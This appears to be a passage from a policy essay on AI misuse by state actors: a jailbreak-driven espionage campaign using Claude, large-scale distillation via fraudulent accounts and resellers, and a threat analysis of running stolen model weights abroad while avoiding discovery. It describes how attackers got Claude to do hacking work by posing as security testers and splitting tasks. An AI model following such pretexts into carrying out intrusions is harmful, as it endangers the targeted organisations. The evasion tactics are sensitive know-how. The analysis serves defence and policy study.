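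Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the operation against roughly thirty organizations, which Anthropic attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers persuaded Claude to help by claiming to work for cybersecurity firms testing their clients' defenses. They broke the work into small tasks that looked harmless on their own, and Claude did 80 to 90 percent of it without human help. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the break-ins succeeded.

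The Chinese state-sponsored group exposed itself by working so intensively. At its peak it made thousands of requests, several per second, which no human team could have done. Anthropic, an American company, noticed the activity in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days tracing its extent, banning accounts and warning victims. By the end, Anthropic knew whom the group was spying on and how.

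Distillation is less secret, but it has happened on a far larger scale. In February 2026, according to Lawfare, Anthropic said Chinese laboratories had collected 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and Google reported an attack that used 100,000 queries to Gemini. Anthropic's September report gives much higher figures.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
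| --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | May to July | more than 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | more than 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | more than 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | more than 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | more than 400,000 |

Anthropic competes with these companies, but the NSA, CISA and FBI named four of the five in their own advisory that month. According to the agencies, the companies sent their requests through the developers' own services, cloud providers and resellers that hide who the customer is. The companies also used "transfer stations", a gray market of middlemen who get around American companies' bans on Chinese customers.

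Anthropic found the campaigns by looking for accounts that behaved alike or seemed to belong to the same network of middlemen, and working out which company was behind them. It also uses software that recognizes attempts to extract Claude's reasoning. Requests that go through a cloud provider are harder to catch. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, explains that the provider's privacy promises can keep the developer from seeing who sent a request or what it asked. The agencies therefore advise developers, cloud providers and resellers to compare what they see, since each may see only a small part of a campaign.

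Anthropic publicly named Moonshot and DeepSeek in February. On April 23, the White House accused Chinese groups of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American AI. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) noted that the accusation could complicate President Trump's coming visit to Beijing. All of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges came after that accusation. Better detection may explain part of the increase, but Moonshot and DeepSeek did continue after Anthropic named them.

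How much this reveals about the Chinese government depends on its role. The three agencies say it was probably aware of the campaigns. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* says leaders in Beijing tacitly encourage distillation but don't direct it. If that is right, distillation mostly shows what companies will risk when their government doesn't object.

### What these operations put at risk

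A believer in deterrence could reply that none of these operations put a stolen model at risk. The distillers risked accounts, which are easy to replace. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second group. A platform that gave virus researchers in countries Anthropic does not serve Chinese-style covert access was working again within days of a ban.

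The espionage group also took care to risk little. It relied almost entirely on hacking tools that anyone can download for free, so Anthropic's discovery didn't expose valuable malware. The group lost its accounts, its list of targets and whatever access the victims then shut off. A thief whose rented server was discovered could lose all of that, plus its source in the laboratory and its exclusive hold on the model, neither of which it could replace in a few days.

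This reply is only partly convincing. Target lists are among the things a spy agency most wants to hide, and the group typed them into an American company's product. A group that accepted that risk would probably also accept the risk that someone might read its prompts on a server in Malaysia. The Russian operators exposed their custom malware too. But the cases don't show whether either group would risk an agent inside an American laboratory, because neither had to.

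The operations also involved models that anyone could pay to use. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which are not available to the public. A state that can use a good American model through false accounts has less reason to steal one, so it would most likely steal a model it couldn't otherwise reach. It would also have the most reason to keep such a model secret, and might be more careful with it than these groups were with Claude.

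### How the use changes the choice

A short hacking campaign is the easiest reason to justify running a stolen model abroad. It might take a month and a few hundred chips, and the thief would get most of the benefit while the model was still well ahead of free models. In the 2025 campaign, Claude took one to four hours to find a weakness and develop an attack, and a human then reviewed the result for a few minutes. A thief with hundreds of copies could therefore attack many targets in a month. The attacks would leave traces that might lead investigators to the server, but the thief may have closed its account by then.

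AI research takes much longer. The Cipher Brief argues that stolen internal models could speed up Chinese AI development, but using them this way would require running thousands of chips for months. The thief would also have to put its own unreleased code and ideas on the foreign servers, so a break-in could expose its research along with the stolen model.

The table compares these uses, assuming a 3 percent monthly risk of exposure at each data center. The sizes are invented. A group of 320 B200s is just under the threshold in the November 2026 rule, while 3,200 in one place would be almost ten times the threshold.

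| Use | Time | B200 chips | Data centers | Chance of exposure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hacking campaign | 1 month | 320 | 1 | 3% |
| AI research at one site | 6 months | 3,200 | 1 | 17% |
| AI research at ten sites | 6 months | 3,200 | 10 | 84% |

Splitting the research among ten sites keeps each site below the threshold but makes it very likely that somebody will discover the operation. The 84 percent figure assumes that the risks are independent. If the same front company rented at every site, one discovery could expose all ten. A single large site carries a lower risk of discovery in this calculation, but the operator would need a license if it knew the customer was Chinese, and 3,200 chips would attract more attention than 320.

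Long research projects are therefore better run on domestic servers, which favors China over sanctioned states such as Russia and North Korea. Those states could run a hacking campaign on rented servers but would struggle to keep access to thousands of chips abroad for half a year.

A public service would be the hardest use to hide, because the developer could query the model and test it for trigger phrases. Running the service in the thief's own country would prevent a police raid but not this kind of test, so the location of the servers matters much less here than the decision to give the public access. A thief would offer a stolen model to the public only if it didn't mind being identified, or if it had changed the model so much that the developer might not recognize it.

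### Middle courses

A thief could keep the full stolen model at home, use its answers to train a smaller one, and run only the smaller one on foreign servers. The Cipher Brief calls this "take and transfer" and points out that DeepSeek has already passed the reasoning abilities of its R1 model on to smaller models.

If police then seized the foreign server, they would find a model that resembled an American one but contained none of its weights. It would look like the product of ordinary distillation, for which the United States has so far punished China very little. The thief would also have an advantage over companies that distill through false accounts. Anthropic hides much of Claude's reasoning from customers and bans the distillers it finds, but a thief with the weights could read everything the model wrote.

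The smaller model would be less capable, and making it would take time. CNAS cites an Epoch AI estimate that DeepSeek trained R1 on about 6.4 billion tokens of example answers. A home installation generating 10,000 tokens per second could produce that many in about a week. Selecting the answers, training the new model and testing it would take longer. If the whole process took a month, it would use up a seventh to a quarter of a four-to-seven-month lead. The thief might accept that for routine work, but would probably still want the original for the hardest hacking tasks.

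A thief could also run the stolen model on a small installation at home for only the most difficult problems, and run a free open-weight model abroad for everything else. This would suit a sanctioned state with a few dozen smuggled chips. The state would get less out of the stolen model than it would with thousands of rented chips, but a raid abroad would reveal only software that anyone can download.

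A friendly host would be less likely to raid the server, but it would want its own copy of the model. If Russia ran a stolen model in China, for instance, it might openly offer the Chinese government a copy in exchange for computing power. Russia would lose its exclusive hold on the model, but that would be better than China copying the weights in secret and giving nothing in return.

The thief could also wait for an open-weight model to catch up. Open-weight models have recently matched closed ones in hacking after four to seven months, and a state could then run one on rented foreign chips without having a theft to hide. The delay would matter little if the state planned to spy on the same ministries for years, but far more if it expected a war within weeks, or if the victim was using its own copy of the model to find and fix the flaws that the thief hoped to exploit.
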